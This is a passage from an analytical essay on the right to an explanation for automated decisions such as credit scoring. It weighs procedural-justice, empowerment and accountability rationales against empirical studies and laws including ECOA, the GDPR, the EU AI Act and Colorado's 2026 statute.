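Strandburg also answers the common objection that human minds are black boxes too. The law makes officials give reasons because they are inscrutable and prone to bias, and it doesn't expect those reasons to reproduce their thoughts. So a forum needs an explanation to be faithful about what the rule is, what evidence supports it and how it performs, but it can often do without knowing what the rulemakers privately felt, as long as the reasons they give hold up. Respecting applicants may require more, because an applicant who wants to know whether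 the lender took them seriously is partly asking about its motives.

Giving reasons also has value for the public even when it does not lead to better rules. Strandburg quotes Jerry Mashaw, who bases due process on dignity, as saying that authority without reasons treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power". So a government may owe this respect to citizens collectively when it makes a rule, as well as to each person when it applies one. Strandburg thinks this argument applies less strongly to companies, because their customers do not usually have a right to set the agenda.

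### If it works, why explain it?

Buijsman summarises the arguments of several philosophers who think organisations can justify using an opaque model by showing that it is reliable. Alex London points out that doctors have often relied on treatments without understanding why they worked. If a hospital prefers a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need. London concludes that putting explanations first is a mistake where nobody understands the underlying causes.

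Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma take a similar view, but for them reliability requires more than a good test score. Experts must also have grounds for thinking that the output is a sensible guide to the decision. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this requirement even if it scored well, because experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality. Durán and Jongsma write that their approach to opacity "makes no attempts to solve it".

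One reason for wanting explanations is to detect discrimination. Maya Krishnan replies that investigators can find discrimination in the distribution of results and correct it without understanding the model. Another reason is to help people combine a model's advice with their own judgment, and Krishnan thinks knowing which inputs the model considered is enough for that.

These arguments are more compatible with accountability than they may seem. A lender that shows a regulator its error rates by race and sex is explaining its conduct, and the regulator can question the figures and punish the lender if they are bad. On the reliability view, the lender need not also explain the model. If the opaque model would wrongly refuse fewer people than the readable formula, a regulator could reasonably tell the lender to use the opaque one.

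However, lenders have more trouble establishing reliability than hospitals do. If a model wrongly classifies a patient as healthy, the patient will often fall ill, and the hospital may find out. A lender doesn't normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, because it never lent them the money. Its figures for wrongful refusals are therefore partly estimates, based on assumptions about people it knows little about. It could lend to a random sample of those it would otherwise refuse, but that costs money. Until it does something like this, its claim that the model works applies mainly to the people it accepted.

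### When a better model gave worse decisions

Buijsman mainly replies that accurate advice doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, as Buijsman reports it, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85 percent of the time did worse overall than those whose system was right 75 percent of the time. The recruiters with the better system spent less time on the task and clicked less, apparently because they relied on it to do the work. Experience improved recruiters' performance with the weaker system but reduced it with the better one.

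People also adjust too little to what they are told about a model's accuracy. In a study by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman cites, participants agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and still 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate. If a regulator made lenders print an accuracy figure on every score, loan officers might therefore use the scores much as before.

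These results count against the idea that accuracy is enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Dell'Acqua's comparison, as Buijsman describes it, concerned the system's accuracy, not the quality of its explanations. In a more relevant study by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it just as much after its answers got worse. Explanations seemed to keep people alert, although a puzzle is easier to check than a prediction about a stranger's debts.

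A defender of reliability could draw the opposite conclusion from the recruiters. If people do badly with a good system because they stop paying attention, perhaps the employer should let the system decide alone. Buijsman's argument about advice doesn't apply to a lender that does this, since there is no loan officer to become careless. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final results, there is no case against it based on results.

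The second part of the reply does apply to full automation. Organisations have to correct mistakes over time, and Buijsman argues that this is harder when nobody knows why the mistakes happened. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess the cause from the colour and shape, but subtler errors leave no such clue. A person may also accept every fact in their file and still dispute how the model weighed those facts, which they can't do without knowing something about the weighing.

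It is uncertain how much explanations would help developers fix a model. Even with a correct diagnosis, developers can often do little except retrain the model on different data. Buijsman mentions newer techniques that isolate the parts of a neural network behind a particular behaviour, but changing those parts can have unintended effects. Buijsman admits that the hope of precise repairs may be "to some extent wishful thinking".

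### Explaining the decision and leaving the model opaque

Since nobody can yet explain complex models properly, strictly requiring such explanations would ban these models from serious decisions. Buijsman proposes requiring organisations to explain the final decision rather than the model. They could then use an opaque model as long as it doesn't supply the decision's content.

One example is a system that helps doctors diagnose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It offers possible diagnoses and suggests which further tests would reduce the uncertainty, without recommending a conclusion. The doctors then decide using tests they understand, and they can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the software. In another example, a health insurer's system pays high-scoring claims automatically. An employee examines each of the other claims without the system's help, having been told only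 that the case is complicated. The insurer pays many of these claims too, and when it rejects one, the employee knows why.

The invented lender could copy this by approving everyone who scores 100 or more and passing the rest to loan officers who don't see the score. The applicant with 80 points would then get a decision from someone who had read the file and could give their own reasons. This fits the argument from respect well and also answers the complaint that nobody thought about the case.

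Letting an opaque formula approve some applicants and sending the rest to loan officers does less for accountability. Buijsman says that approved claims need no contestation or accountability, but the approvals affect everyone else. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally likely to repay, and the formula immediately approves 70 percent of one and 50 percent of the other. If the loan officers treat both groups alike and approve half of the remaining applicants in each, the first group ends up with 85 percent approved and the second with 75 percent. Loan officers can give every refused applicant an honest explanation, but none of those explanations will mention the step that caused the gap. Only someone who examines the formula's approvals will find it, so the lender must still answer for the opaque part of the process, at least by reporting its results.

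### What 168 legal cases can tell us

Most of these arguments concern what a forum ought to need. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, looks at what happened when people challenged automated decisions, using 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. Stewart searched legal databases and reviewed about 800 results, then added enforcement actions by American regulators and cases from academic surveys, journalists and campaign groups. Each case had to involve a formal challenge to a decision against someone in which an algorithm played a material role.

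Stewart classified how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. Partial access might mean only outputs or overall patterns. Stewart separately rated the explanation the organisation gave, from specific factors with weights or thresholds down to no explanation. A case counted as a success if it ended in a favourable judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding against the organisation or a settlement of at least $50,000. Two weeks later, Stewart classified 50 of the cases again and reached the same answer on evidence in 47 and on explanations in 44, but no second person checked the classifications.

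The table shows how many of the finished cases succeeded.

| Explanation the organisation gave | Challengers had evidence | Challengers had none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| General | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Challenges to automated decisions succeeded more often when the challenger had access to evidence, while the quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Eric Loomis lost his challenge to a Wisconsin court's use of a commercial risk score in sentencing him. He could not check how the program had weighed its inputs or compare his score with other people's. By contrast, an American regulator won $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after data on many applicants showed that its system filtered out older ones. The regulator needed evidence of that pattern, and a well-written explanation would not have helped.

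Stewart says that these figures do not show that evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the sample. People who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their case before it counts as a loss. An organisation may settle when the evidence looks embarrassing. Experienced lawyers choose promising cases, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in them, so the strength of a case could explain both the evidence and the victory.

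The way Stewart chose and classified the cases probably exaggerates the difference further. Stewart took consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings from the regulators' files. Nearly all of these count as successes by definition, and government agencies had evidence in every finished case they brought. In doubtful cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims stayed general, which comes close to measuring how strong the case was.

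The group without evidence is also very small, and it is unclear which cases belong in it. Stewart's totals for finished cases vary between 11 and 13. The discussion lists a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates among the cases that failed despite evidence, but the case list records it as having none. At least three of the failures were claims against Uber or Lyft that arbitration clauses blocked, so the drivers might have lost in court whatever evidence they had. Six more cases failed with full evidence, and Stewart attributes those failures to Section 230, an American law that protects online platforms from many claims.

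The study is therefore weak evidence about how much access to evidence would help the next applicant. It supports quite well the more modest point that an explanation alone gives only the organisation's side. A forum that can't test the explanation can only believe or disbelieve it, and courts tend not to rule against a company just because they disbelieve its explanation.

The study also can't show that explanations are useless, because it leaves out people who decided not to sue after receiving a convincing reason and people who used the reason to correct an error quickly. A letter summarising the lender's files adds little once a challenger has the files, but the letter may have prompted the challenger to ask for them.

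Stewart recommends letting people test a system themselves, much as Huang and Grote would let Kenji ask whether his race had mattered. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference. Stewart defends this right by arguing that people deserve a chance to present evidence, whether or not it would change their result. This is an argument from procedural justice, but it is more about having a say than receiving reasons. It resembles the finding that people value being heard.

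### Is an explanation only a means?

If audits, outcome statistics and tests like Maria's hold organisations to account better than explanations do, a right to an explanation may be unnecessary. Karlan and Kugelberg make a similar argument against several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of an individual decision, a right based on public reason, as in Binns's argument, and a right to an explanation of the whole system. They think each version is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure its intended benefit, and that the exceptions are too rare to support a right.

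This is a fairly strong objection to the accountability rationale. Even the pneumonia case supports only letting experts or regulators inspect models, which is much less than a right to an explanation for every patient. Karlan and Kugelberg might have more trouble showing that regulators can do without any account of a system, since statistics alone can't show what a lender was trying to achieve or what alternatives it rejected.

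Rarity matters only if explanations are a means to something else, so it hardly affects the inherent-value rationale. Someone who thinks that giving reasons is part of respecting a person will say that nothing can replace it, just as money can't replace an apology, and will reject any test that compares explanations with alternatives. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, does judge a right by whether it does better than the alternatives, so the dispute with that paper is largely about how good the alternatives are.

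Karlan and Kugelberg's claim that some explanations are impossible poses a more serious problem. Nobody can have a duty to state reasons that nobody can discover, and the argument from respect rules out inventing them. The lender could still honestly describe its policy and say that it can't explain the individual result. If that isn't enough, the applicant is really objecting to the lender's choice of a model it couldn't explain. Respect would then have to be important enough to justify giving up whatever accuracy the model added.

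They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification from automated decisions than from comparable uses of science in public policy. This form of the objection doesn't apply to the argument from respect, which doesn't single out computers, but the comparison still challenges it. When a central bank raises interest rates on the advice of an economic model, that may lead to a family losing its house, yet hardly anyone thinks the bank owes that family an individual explanation. A defender could answer that the bank made no decision about this family, whereas the lender considered and rejected one person's application. That seems a real difference, though it might not matter much to a family that has lost its house.

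## Which reasons do explanation laws rest on?

A lender in the United States must explain to an applicant why it refused a loan, but a central bank does not have to explain a rise in interest rates to the families who lose their homes because of it. Lawmakers who create a duty to explain must decide who has to explain, after which decisions and in how much detail. Their choices are evidence of what they wanted explanations for, though imperfect evidence, because legislators compromise and a duty created for one purpose may serve others.

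### Reasons for refused credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. In 1976 Congress added a duty to give refused applicants reasons. The Senate committee responsible thought lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. It also expected applicants to correct any mistakes and to learn where their credit fell short, which it called "a pervasive and valuable educational benefit". The first purpose closely matches the accountability rationale and the other two closely match empowerment. None of them depends on respect for the applicant.

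The lender has 30 days to notify the applicant. It can include its reasons or, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* notes, tell the applicant about the right to request them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors they actually considered or scored. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

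A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. According to the commentary, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The invented applicant, who has lived at one address for three years, would probably guess that this was too short. With the old scorecard that gave more points to people who had just moved in, the guess would be only half right. A lender must also disclose a factor whose connection with repayment is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. If it considered which web browser the applicant used, it would have to say so, but it would not have to explain why it used such a strange rule. Selbst and Barocas wanted documentation to solve this problem.

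The lender also has some freedom in choosing which reasons are principal. It is permitted to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed. If all applicants average $60,000 in income, the main reason is income, where the invented applicant falls furthest below them, by 40 points, as in the SHAP example. But if those who only just passed average $42,000 in income, two years at their address and no missed payments, the main reason by that comparison is the missed payment. The applicant falls 30 points below them on missed payments and only 4 on income, and does better on address.

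The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when a lender refuses an applicant based on outside information, usually a credit report. The lender must tell the applicant that it used this information and disclose any credit score it used, along with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Because these factors explain only the score, the lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. An applicant can sue a lender that breaks ECOA's rules, but most courts have held that only government agencies can enforce the FCRA's duty to notify applicants. Neither act entitles a refused applicant to a new decision.

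In 2026 the CFPB weakened the anti-discrimination law that the duty to give reasons was meant to support. It removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a formula that unintentionally disadvantaged a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists this among three changes that took effect on July 21, and does not list any change to the duty to give reasons. The CFPB also withdrew some guidance documents in 2025, but the requirement that reasons be accurate is in the commentary itself. Applicants can therefore still use a refusal letter to find a mistake, but the letter is now less useful as evidence against a neutral-looking factor that happens to exclude more people of one race.

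### A phone contract in Vienna

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules that apply when a decision is automated, whether or not it concerns credit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let people express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" without being asked, and Article 15 lets people request it.

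The leading case on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet answered that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score and other information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

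The judges first looked at the word "meaningful", whose translation varies between the official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese texts use words for "useful", the Romanian text says "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish texts stress importance. In English, the word can mean that information is valuable or that people can understand it. This wording could support more than one rationale. The judges treated the meanings as complementary and looked to the purpose of the right. They held that, for fully automated decisions, its main purpose is to enable a person "effectively to exercise the rights" to express a view and contest the decision.

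This empowerment rationale shaped what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers. The European judges held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. But a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a fairwashed list of rules would not be enough, even if it were readable. Dun & Bradstreet also had to account for the difference between what it told CK and the result it gave the phone company.

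The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation can fail to serve the purpose they had just identified because, as Huang and Grote's examples showed, the nearest counterfactual can miss the error or discrimination that someone needs to know about to contest a decision. A separate part of Article 15 would give CK more protection by letting her see and check her data. The judges left the Austrian court to decide whether a counterfactual would be sufficient in her case.

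The duty to explain in this case fell on Dun & Bradstreet, which calculated the score, and not on the phone company that turned CK away. That makes sense if explanations are for contesting decisions, since Dun & Bradstreet knew how it had scored her. If explanations are owed out of respect, the phone company had at least as much reason to give one. If Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which can check that claim, as CK could not, and weighs the interests on both sides.

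In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons (2019) had read the regulation differently, arguing that the debate over an individual right to explanation distracts from provisions that make institutions justify the design of their systems to regulators. They also think accountability is valuable in itself, because citizens who demand and receive justifications take part in governing themselves. If so, explanations could be valuable as part of accountability, and not only for the errors they expose. The 2025 ruling doesn't reject this view of the regulation as a whole, but it treats Article 15 as a tool for the person affected.

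*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025), an opinion piece, comes closer to procedural justice by describing these rights as safeguards of both fair results and fair procedures. Articles 13 and 14 give this reading some support, since they require companies to provide the information "to ensure fair and transparent processing". But "fair" could mean several things there, and the judges were much more specific about the purpose of Article 15. Douglas also doubts that current techniques for approximating complex models are reliable enough to help anyone overturn an unfair decision.

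### Whether the AI Act adds respect

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, even if a human makes the final decision. On request, the organisation that uses the system must explain what part the system played and the "main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

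The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that these harm their fundamental rights, health or safety. The article's words "they consider" give unusual weight to the person's own view. The required content also has some connection with dignity. A rejected candidate who learns that a computer ranked the applications and a manager merely approved the ranking still doesn't know which qualification to get, but this information does address the complaint that a machine was deciding.

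Still, the act's preamble gives the explanation a practical purpose, which is to help people use the rights they have. A manual on the Austrian Social Ministry's website similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. They also need to know the system's role, because someone who wants to challenge a decision has to know whether to question the software or the manager. Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to a new decision.

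It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. The AI Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, but did not mention Article 86. Steptoe, a law firm, reads the regulation as changing only the dates of provisions it specifically addresses, which would mean Article 86 already applies. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, and the regulation largely exempts systems in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly. Read literally, the regulation may leave a private lender's existing model outside Article 86 indefinitely. Organisations whose systems are intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

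### What a hearing is worth

The Constitution places a more general duty on American governments. They may not deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without "due process of law", whether or not a computer is involved. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had to decide what due process required before New York City ended someone's welfare payments. The city already gave written notice and allowed a written reply, but it held a full hearing only after the payments stopped.

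The Court required a hearing before termination. Recipients had to get notice "detailing the reasons for a proposed termination", with a chance to speak, present evidence and question hostile witnesses. After the hearing, the official had to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. Recipients needed the advance reasons so they could defend themselves, which is an empowerment rationale. The official's later statement was meant to show that the decision rested on the law and on what people had said at the hearing, which is closer to accountability. Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, also appealed to the nation's commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons within its borders".

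Six years later, the Court largely dropped the language of dignity. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Court set out three factors for judges to weigh:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. the risk that existing procedures will lead to a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

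Suppose a benefits agency stops payments to 1,000 people a year, 50 of them by mistake. A letter of reasons costs $20 to prepare, or $20,000 for everyone. If the letters would let 20 of those 50 people prove the mistake in time, and each wrongful loss does $3,000 worth of harm, the letters prevent $60,000 of harm and are worth sending. Now suppose the agency hires a reviewer who catches nearly every mistake, so that the letters would help only two people. They would then prevent only $6,000 of harm for the same $20,000, and would not be worth sending. The Court did no such arithmetic, and judges rarely have such numbers. But the example shows that, on this reasoning, an explanation has value only if it helps correct a mistake, so it has none for someone whose benefits the agency rightly stopped.

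Eldridge lost. The Court thought that medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for decisions about disability, and that people on disability benefits were less likely to be destitute than people on welfare. Brennan dissented, pointing out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed. Eldridge had still received an explanation, since the agency had already told him its reasons. It had also given him a chance to reply and let recipients see their files. The Court counted these things in the agency's favour because they made mistakes less likely.

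Jerry Mashaw, who later developed the dignity-based account of due process, complained that same year that the Court had treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. None of the three factors obviously covers a person's wish to take part in a decision or to understand it. A judge could try to count that wish as part of what the person stands to lose, but in Eldridge's case what he stood to lose was his benefits.

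The Court came closer to Mashaw's view in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), about students whom Chicago schools had suspended without a proper hearing. It held that even if the suspensions were justified, the students were entitled to damages of up to one dollar for being denied a proper hearing, because the right to due process does not depend on whether a person would have won. This is the nearest American law comes to recognising a wrong like the one the bankrupt applicant might suffer, although the students were denied a hearing and not just an explanation. The one-dollar limit also seems consistent with the view that such a wrong is real but small, though the students could claim more if they proved that the denial had caused them distress.

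### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The old law would have required organisations to assess the impact of their systems. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops this requirement and many other procedural duties. Lawmakers thus gave up much of the documentation that Selbst and Barocas had favoured but kept a duty to inform individuals.

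The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an organisation to write to a person within 30 days if an automated system materially influenced a decision that went against them. The law covers lending, housing, jobs, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. The letter must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to get further details, such as the system's name and the kinds of personal data it used. It must also tell the person about their rights to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

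These are mainly tools for contesting decisions. Organisations have to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", but the standard for a review is fairly demanding. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, look at the relevant evidence and not simply default to the system's output. A referee who signs finished rulings in five minutes would have trouble meeting that standard. The state attorney general enforces the law, and people can't sue under it themselves.

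The act does not expressly require organisations to give their reasons. An organisation could describe the refusal and the system's role in a letter without saying what counted against the applicant. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would fill this gap by requiring organisations to disclose "the principal reasons for the outcome", much as lenders already do. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) schedules a public hearing for October 26, and the attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules. The act also applies from that date, although a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A lender whose federal notice already contains everything Colorado requires will not have to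 send another.

### People who got what they wanted

Most of these duties begin with bad news. The table shows who has to explain and what someone receives after a favourable decision.

| Law | Who must explain | What triggers the duty | What a successful person gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECOA | The lender | A refusal or other adverse action | The loan or card |
| FCRA | The lender | An adverse decision based on outside information | Sometimes a credit score and its key factors |
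| GDPR | Whoever makes the automated decision | A significant decision, good or bad | The same right to an explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | A significant decision the person considers harmful | Nothing |
| Due process | The government | A loss of life, liberty or property | Nothing |
| Colorado's 2026 act | The organisation using the system | A refusal, a loss or much worse terms | A general notice that the organisation uses such a system |

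Under ECOA, a lender can notify successful applicants by giving them the credit card, without explaining the decision. The broadest version of the inherent-value rationale claims that people deserve to understand important decisions about them because they are rational and autonomous. Approved applicants are as able to understand reasons as refused ones, so on this view they deserve an explanation too. If so, most of these laws leave out a large share of the people who deserve one.

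The absence of letters explaining approvals counts against the claim that people are owed an understanding of every important decision, but not much against the narrower claim that a refused person is owed reasons. The argument from respect concerned serious refusals, and people generally owe others more justification for disadvantaging them than for giving them what they asked for. Successful applicants also seldom want reasons, so explaining every approval might not be worth it.

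Refused applicants who have no use for an explanation are a better test of the narrower claim, and ECOA protects them. A lender would have to tell even the bankrupt applicant that the bankruptcy was the reason, as respect would require. But lenders can't easily tell which applicants might use an explanation, so it is simpler to explain every refusal. Doing so also makes discrimination harder to hide. The rule is therefore consistent with respect, but it isn't good evidence that lawmakers had respect in mind.

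The details of these laws fit the aim of giving people useful information better than the aim of respecting them. A lender that respected an applicant's ability to reason would presumably say why a factor counted, but ECOA does not require this. When an applicant applies through an intermediary, the intermediary may also send the notice on behalf of several lenders, as long as it makes clear which lender gave which reasons. The applicant gets the information, but the lender that refused them never has to address them. CK, likewise, had to get her explanation from a credit agency.

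Even the exceptions in the table can be justified on practical grounds, without assuming that understanding a decision is valuable for its own sake. An approved person can use the GDPR to find errors in a company's data about them that might lead to a refusal next time. American lenders that use credit scores for home loans must give applicants the score and its key factors whether or not they approve the loan, and a successful borrower can use these to look for a better rate.

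Explaining approvals could also help with accountability. If the bank that refused Sam also had to explain its approvals, a white applicant's letter might give the lower threshold, and anyone who saw both letters would know something was wrong.

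## How should one choose a rationale for a duty to explain?

Most current laws concern what people can do with an explanation. A legislator drafting a new duty could start from a different reason. The choice matters because a letter that meets the duty under one rationale can be nearly useless under another. The differences become clear when the invented lender deals with different applicants.

- An approved applicant: the neighbour who earns $60,000 scores 120 and gets the loan.
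- A correct refusal that nothing can change: the lender turns down the bankrupt applicant, who would indeed have defaulted.
- A refusal based on wrong data: the applicant with 80 points never missed a payment. The true score is 110, so the lender should have approved the loan.
- A satisfying but false explanation: a learned model refuses someone mainly because of their web browser. The lender writes that their income would not safely cover the repayments, and they believe it.
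- A faithful account of an unfair rule: the lender takes 30 points off anyone who grew up in foster care, and tells a refused applicant so.
- Bias visible only across thousands of decisions: two groups repay equally often, but the lender refuses 30 percent of one and 34 percent of the other. Every refusal letter is true and sounds sensible.

| Application | Procedural justice requires | Empowerment requires | Accountability requires | Do they agree? |
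| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | No letter, if only refusals need reasons | At most, the data and the score | Records of approvals, for the regulator | Mostly |
| Correct and unchangeable | The true reason and why it counts | At most, notice that nothing will help | The rule and its default figures, for the regulator | No |
| Wrong data | The reason and a chance to answer it | The data, a correction and a new decision | Error rates and repairs at the source | Yes, on letting the applicant check the data |
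| False explanation | The real reason, even if the lie is harmless | The real reason, if the lie misdirects the applicant | The real reason, at least for the regulator | Mostly, but for different reasons |
| Unfair rule | A rule with good reasons behind it | A way to challenge the rule | A judgment on the rule, and power to change it | Yes, on honesty not being enough |
| Hidden bias | Equal treatment, which no letter can supply | Help with comparing many cases | Refusal and repayment figures for each group | On the wrong, but not on how to find it |

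The rationales overlap most in cases of wrong data. If a lender has wrongly recorded a payment as late, only the applicant knows that it arrived on time, so a regulator who wants accurate files has a reason to make the lender show applicants what it has recorded. Respect for applicants is another reason, because a lender that counts something against a person should let them answer it.

The rationales agree less deeply on the false letter about income. Under the empowerment rationale, the letter is a problem because the applicant might take a second job that does nothing for their chances of a loan. If they had already given up on borrowing, the lie would do them little harm. Procedural justice forbids the letter even then, and even if the applicant is satisfied with it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, similarly holds that an explanation has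 to produce a justified understanding, not merely a feeling of understanding.

Tajouri and colleagues report a case from French universities, which are not allowed to select Master's students by their grades. The director of one law programme says staff do so anyway. The official platform then records a rejected candidate's level as "satisfactory", which is supposed to justify the refusal.

The applicant who grew up in foster care still has a complaint after hearing a true explanation of the deduction. They can't change their childhood, so advice about recourse is useless to them, but a way to get rid of the rule would help. A lender that explains the deduction kindly shows the applicant some respect, but it also insults them if it keeps applying the rule.

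Hidden bias is different because no applicant could find it by comparing letters with friends. With 100 applicants from each group, chance would typically shift the gap in refusal rates by 6 or 7 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 from each, the typical shift would be about 1 point.

Pamuk discusses a pattern of this kind in *Beyond Transparency*. When the pandemic cancelled A-level exams, the UK government used a formula to predict students' grades. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A student would not have discovered this pattern from being told that a higher class ranking would have helped. People could trace it to its source once the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. Pamuk says the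 formula broke no law, but there were protests, and two senior officials resigned.

### People whom nothing can help

The rationales disagree most about the bankrupt applicant, and people in that position are not rare. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) trained models on three sets of consumer credit records and looked for refusals that applicants could do nothing to reverse. They counted only limits that apply to everyone, such as being unable to get younger, so the real numbers are probably higher. In the home-equity credit records, these irreversible cases made up 22 percent of refusals under two of the models and 31 percent under another. In a larger set of about 120,000 records, the share ranged from 0.2 to 16.5 percent, depending on the model.

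Some of these people might have repaid, unlike the bankrupt applicant. Two of the home-equity models predicted about equally well, but one left 22 percent of refused applicants unable to change the outcome and the other left 31 percent. Regulating which model the lender picks might therefore do more for empowerment than regulating the lender's letters.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose a different kind of letter, in which the lender names only inputs that the person could change to get approved. They score each input by the share of possible changes to it that would lead the model to approve the person. In their invented example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but oddly not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor scores 1, and age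 scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it. If changing any single input wouldn't help, Cheon and colleagues suggest that the lender could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators.

One sensible worry is that applicants read a list of reasons as a list of things to fix. But silence seems wrong even under the empowerment rationale, because someone who hears nothing may keep applying. Under that rationale, the lender could just tell applicants that nothing they do will change the answer, while procedural justice would also require it to explain why.

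### Who must explain, to whom and when

A drafter has to decide early whether the duty covers companies. When a government makes the automated decisions, the rationales mostly support the same conclusion. For example, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats explaining policy as both a core requirement of due process and a means of accountability.

Which companies have a duty to explain depends on the rationale. Procedural justice depends on how much the decision matters to the person, so it covers any lender whose refusal can keep someone from buying a house. Empowerment matters most where people can't easily go elsewhere. Accountability depends on how much power the company has over people. Lazar thinks an institution governs people when it settles and enforces the norms for some part of their lives, and that companies can do this as well as states. A small lender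 with many competitors hardly governs anyone, but a company whose score every lender uses might.

The legal duty to give reasons often applies only to the state. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's Supreme Court has derived such a duty from natural justice, and it covers administrative decisions regardless of the tools used in making them. Private organisations in India have only narrower duties, such as keeping the data they use accurate.

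The choice of rationale also affects who should receive the explanation. Procedural justice requires the lender to address the applicant. Empowerment requires only that the facts reach someone who can use them on the applicant's behalf, such as a free adviser. Accountability requires an explanation to a regulator or the public, and Pamuk warns against relying on experts alone. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate, and it has been unusually open about its data and methods. Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions about racial bias from this material. Pamuk objects that county officials have not defended the system's goals in a public forum, where the families it affects most could respond.

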